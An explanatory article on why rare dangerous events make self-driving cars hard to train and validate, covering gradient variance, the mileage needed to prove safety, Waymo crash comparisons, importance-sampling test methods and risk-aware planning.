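Giving critical moments more weight helps only if they resemble one another. At that rate, a billion recorded moments would contain about 1,000 critical ones. If these fall into 500 kinds, such as a mattress sliding off a lorry or a cyclist falling in front of the car, the network has about two examples of each. If each example is given a million times the weight, the network will probably memorize those two without learning what to do in a third case of the same kind.

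A driving policy trained on n recorded moments therefore behaves roughly like a tail discounter with a threshold of 1/n, or a higher one if training neglects the few rare examples in the data. Learning also gets harder as the policy improves because, as Liu and Feng point out, a safer car has fewer dangerous moments to learn from.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng use the name "curse of rarity" for the combination of rare dangers and a very large number of possible driving situations. Their mathematical analysis concerns the gradient. Let Y be the gradient from one training sample and p the share of samples that are safety-critical. If ordinary samples contribute zero on average, engineers can estimate the gradient in two ways:

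using all samples: (1/n) Σ Yᵢ

using critical samples only: (1/n) Σ Yᵢ · 1(sample i is critical)

The two estimates have the same mean. Liu and Feng prove that if critical and ordinary samples have the same mean squared gradient, the variance of the first estimate is at least 1/p times that of the second. They describe this as exponential growth with rarity, but they define rarity as −log₁₀ p, so the minimum ratio between the variances is ten times larger for an event ten times rarer.

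Suppose that every gradient has a typical size of 1, that the critical ones all point the same way, and that the ordinary ones average to zero. If 1,000 of a billion samples are critical, the noise in an estimate that uses all the samples is about 32 times as large as the gradient itself. Using only the critical samples reduces the noise to about 3% of the gradient. The accuracy of this second estimate still depends on how many critical samples the data contains. With only one, it would typically be off by about 100%.

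The assumption that ordinary samples contribute nothing does not fit every task. A driving policy learns to keep a car in its lane from ordinary driving, so engineers cannot discard those samples when they train a complete policy. The assumption is more realistic when a network learns how surrounding traffic could cause a crash. Even then, the critical samples must include near misses as well as crashes so that the network can learn what separates the two.

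### How many miles would prove a car safe

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were no more dangerous than human drivers. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet that has caused no deaths needs about

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time.

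Comparing rates of less severe outcomes takes far less driving. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough for the same comparison.

The 275 million miles are a minimum that assumes no deaths. The requirement rises to about 435 million miles with one death, 580 million with two and 1.6 billion with ten. These figures come from the Poisson distribution, which suits small counts. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes several earlier estimates of billions of miles for using a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. A company should fix the length of its test in advance. If it extends the test after each death, a dangerous fleet has more than a 5% chance of eventually passing.

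Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet as safe as human drivers would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, with 96 deaths, before its death rate could be estimated to within 20%.

The answer also depends on whether the comparison counts deaths, crashes or vehicles. Driverless Future, a commentator's blog, objects that Kalra and Paddock counted deaths instead of fatal crashes, although one crash can kill several people. The blog's figures would raise the 275 million miles to about 300 million. Counting crashed vehicles would lower the mileage, because a crash between two human drivers involves two vehicles from the human population, while a crash between a robotaxi and a human driver involves only one from the fleet. A fair comparison therefore uses crashed vehicles per mile for both groups.

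### What fleet data can settle in 2026

Waymo, a robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo says it drives over four million miles a week, so it would have passed 275 million in early July. At that pace, driving 8.8 billion miles would take about 42 years.

The table compares the fleet's crashes with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts are approximate because they are calculated from the rounded differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

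| Outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |

For all three outcomes, the difference is far too large to be chance. Even for serious injuries, three crashes are compatible with a long-run average of at most about nine over this distance, less than a sixth of the human figure.

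It is still unclear how Waymo's fleet compares with human drivers on deaths. Waymo does not publish a separate count because, it says, it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so the fleet would need a record of no deaths to come close to the 95% standard.

Waymo has also simulated its system in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The system avoided all the crashes when it took the place of the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it took the place of the other driver. This is useful evidence about the mistakes that kill people now, but human crashes can't reveal fatal mistakes that only a machine would make.

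The comparison covers surface streets, not freeways, in five urban areas that get little snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also point to the fleet's reliance on pre-mapped roads. Serious injuries are harder to count than airbag deployments, because Waymo classifies them from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time.

Waymo made the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require and published the underlying data. A second study, which Waymo conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re, provides a partial check because it used insurance claims, though it is not fully independent. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's fleet had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers.

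The 271 million miles also combine many versions of the software. Suppose a new version has driven for four weeks, or 16 million miles, without a death. By the rule of three, its death rate could still be about 17 times the human average. Engineers therefore need evidence from simulation before they release a new version.

### Removing the uneventful moments from a test

A simulated test needs a definition of failure. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) measures how close the car comes to a collision, in seconds, and estimates the probability that this time falls below a safety threshold. The paper argues that a simple rule such as "obey every traffic law" is inadequate, since a car might have to run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck.

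Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated traffic to make such failures more common. The surrounding vehicles mostly behave as in recorded driving, but a neural network decides when one of them should do something dangerous, such as cutting in. The researchers removed uninformative moments from the network's training as follows:

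1. Simulate the car under test in ordinary traffic.
2. At every step, calculate the "criticality", a deliberately high estimate of the chance of a crash within the next second or so.
3. Discard the steps with no meaningful risk and join the remaining ones together.
4. Train the network on this shortened record, passing the final reward back through the critical steps only.

In one simulated crash, a vehicle cut in front of the car and forced it to brake. Another vehicle changed lanes into the car 2.8 seconds later, causing the crash. The 28 steps between the two manoeuvres were uncritical, and removing them made the manoeuvres consecutive.

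Feng and colleagues first trained the network to cause as many crashes as possible. Their method discarded 99.3% of the steps, and the network learned to raise the crash rate. Ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same algorithm and reward but keeping all the steps, made no progress.

They then trained the traffic to act as a proposal distribution for importance sampling, in order to estimate a crash rate. The table shows how many tests they needed to estimate the rate to within 30% with 90% confidence.

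| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

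On the test tracks, a real car drove among virtual vehicles. The track figures for ordinary traffic were calculated, because nobody could drive 25 million tests.

In the first test, the trained traffic made crashes about 20,000 times as common but sped up testing by a factor of only 2,100. The speed-up was smaller because the trained traffic needed almost 300 crashes to reach the required precision, while ordinary traffic would need about 30. It needed more because some of its crashes had much larger importance weights than others.

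A high crash rate was again a poor sign of accuracy. In one version, the training data came from the same policy the network was learning. Crashes became more frequent during training, but the estimate of the true crash rate was too low. Feng and colleagues corrected this by gathering the data with a separate, fixed policy.

The tests covered different road layouts and the movements of other vehicles, but not conditions such as weather, so the estimated crash rate leaves out dangers such as snow on the car's sensors.

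### Recognizing danger without too many false alarms

Removing uneventful moments is safe only if the criticality measure detects every important danger. A dangerous situation that scores zero will be missing from the training data. A measure that errs toward caution avoids this but keeps many harmless moments.

Suppose one moment in a million is critical, and a detector catches 99% of critical moments but also flags 0.1% of ordinary ones. It will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each critical moment it catches. At ten moments per second, that is about 36 false alarms an hour, which is far too many if each one makes the car brake.

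In *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) propose training a predictor in stages, each on data with a higher share of critical moments than the last. The detector in the example could serve as a first stage. About one in 1,000 of the moments it flags is critical, which is close to the range that Liu and Feng say existing methods can handle.

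*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022) presents deep importance sampling, which also uses a network to recognize danger, but then searches for the most probable conditions that the network classifies as dangerous. The method draws test conditions from a proposal distribution around these points and weights the results.

In one test of deep importance sampling, a car cuts in front of the self-driving car while another follows close behind. The crash probability was about 2 in 100,000. Deep importance sampling needed 179,000 simulations to reach a 20% relative error, while plain sampling needed 431,000. That is only a 2.4-fold reduction, and training the network and finding the dangerous points take extra computation.

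The method saved more samples in a test of software that reads traffic signs. Random noise in the images caused about two misreadings per million, and the method needed 43 times fewer samples than plain sampling. With less noise, misreadings were rarer and the estimated saving rose to 659 times. However, the search for dangerous points took 72 hours and stopped at the first 100, although there were many more. In the main comparison, a plain sample of 100,000 images contained only one misreading, so it was a weak check on the estimate.

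Arief and colleagues also tested versions that give an upper bound on the risk. These needed even fewer samples, but the bounds were between 2.5 and 14 times the true value. Such a bound may be enough to show that a car meets a fixed limit, but it's much less useful for choosing between two designs with similar crash rates. The bound also assumes that a larger disturbance never turns a dangerous situation into a safe one, which is not always true in traffic. For example, a car that cuts in very early may leave more room than one that cuts in slightly later.

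### Planning for what other drivers might do

A better test does not by itself improve the car's driving. LEADER, a planner by Danesh and colleagues, uses importance sampling while the car is driving. It considers the 20 nearest road users and the routes each might take. One network sets how often the planner should sample each route, and a second predicts the value the planner will estimate for the resulting plan. The first network is trained to lower that estimate, while the planner searches for the best plan it can find.

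For example, a vehicle beside the car is more likely to merge right, away from the car, than left, into its path. LEADER samples the left merge more often, and the car slows down in case it happens. The importance weights still account for how unlikely this merge is.

Danesh and colleagues ran 400 simulated tests in dense traffic, using maps of Addis Ababa, Singapore and Swindon. LEADER had 0.007 collisions per 1,000 steps, compared with 0.014 for a planner that sampled every route equally often and 0.016 for one that favoured routes leading to an early collision. It also travelled farther than either, so its lower collision rate did not come from overly cautious driving. Two reinforcement-learning methods did much worse, with 0.038 and 0.05 collisions per 1,000 steps.

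The planner that sampled all routes equally already sampled unlikely routes more often than they occur, so the comparison does not show how much LEADER improves on sampling routes at their natural rates. With steps of a third of a second, LEADER still collided about once every 13 hours of simulated driving. It also assumed that the car could see all nearby road users, so it had no routes to sample for anyone hidden from view.

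### Generated scenes and reasoning models

Engineers can also generate dangerous scenes for a car to practise on. The traffic that Feng and colleagues trained produces many near misses that might serve this purpose, but they left that experiment for future work. Each of their scenes has a known weight under the traffic model, which engineers could use to keep the car from learning that every neighbouring vehicle is about to cut in. A video generator, by contrast, may produce a convincing picture of a rare accident but no estimate of how often such accidents occur.

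A generated scene can also look realistic without being useful for training. Engineers should train one policy with the generated scenes and another without them, then compare their collisions on real or independently simulated events that neither policy was trained on. They should also compare how often each policy brakes unnecessarily.

Liu and Feng suggest that models with better reasoning could need fewer examples. People typically learn to drive in under 100 hours, and a vision-language model, which learns from both images and text, might recognize a mattress on the road as an obstacle even if no driving record contains one. They present this as a promising direction rather than a measured improvement in safety, and warn that such models can hallucinate. A driving model also has to recognize the obstacle early enough for the car to respond.

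### Was the situation rare, or did the car handle it badly?

Companies may describe a crash as a rare event when the situation was common and the car handled it badly. A human driver may never encounter an event that happens once in a million miles, but a fleet that drives four million miles a week will encounter it about four times a week. Waymo similarly says that, at its scale, its cars regularly encounter pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars.

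Waymo's figures suggest that many of its remaining injury crashes are of an ordinary type, since 88 of the 183 were front-to-rear collisions. The fleet had 48% fewer of these collisions than expected from human drivers, compared with 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. The figures do not show who was at fault, and in many of the front-to-rear collisions another driver may have hit the back of a Waymo car. An ordinary type of crash can also have an unusual cause, so engineers need to examine individual cases.

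Engineers can reconstruct an incident in a simulator and vary the speeds, positions and timing. Suppose a situation arises once in 10,000 miles and the car crashes in one of 1,000 variations. The fleet will then have such a crash about once in ten million miles, the same rate as if the situation arose once in ten million miles and the car crashed every time. In the first case, engineers need to find the unusual combination that causes the crash. In the second, the car has never learned to handle the situation, so a single staged test would reveal the problem.

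When a train destroyed a delivery robot in Miami, the robot's operator blamed a rare hardware failure, but the danger was foreseeable. A robot could also stop on the tracks because of a flat battery, a jammed wheel or a lost connection, and trains are expected at any railway crossing. Engineers can prepare for this without knowing the probability of each fault. They can place a robot on a closed section of track, switch it off, and check whether anyone could move it or warn the train driver in time.
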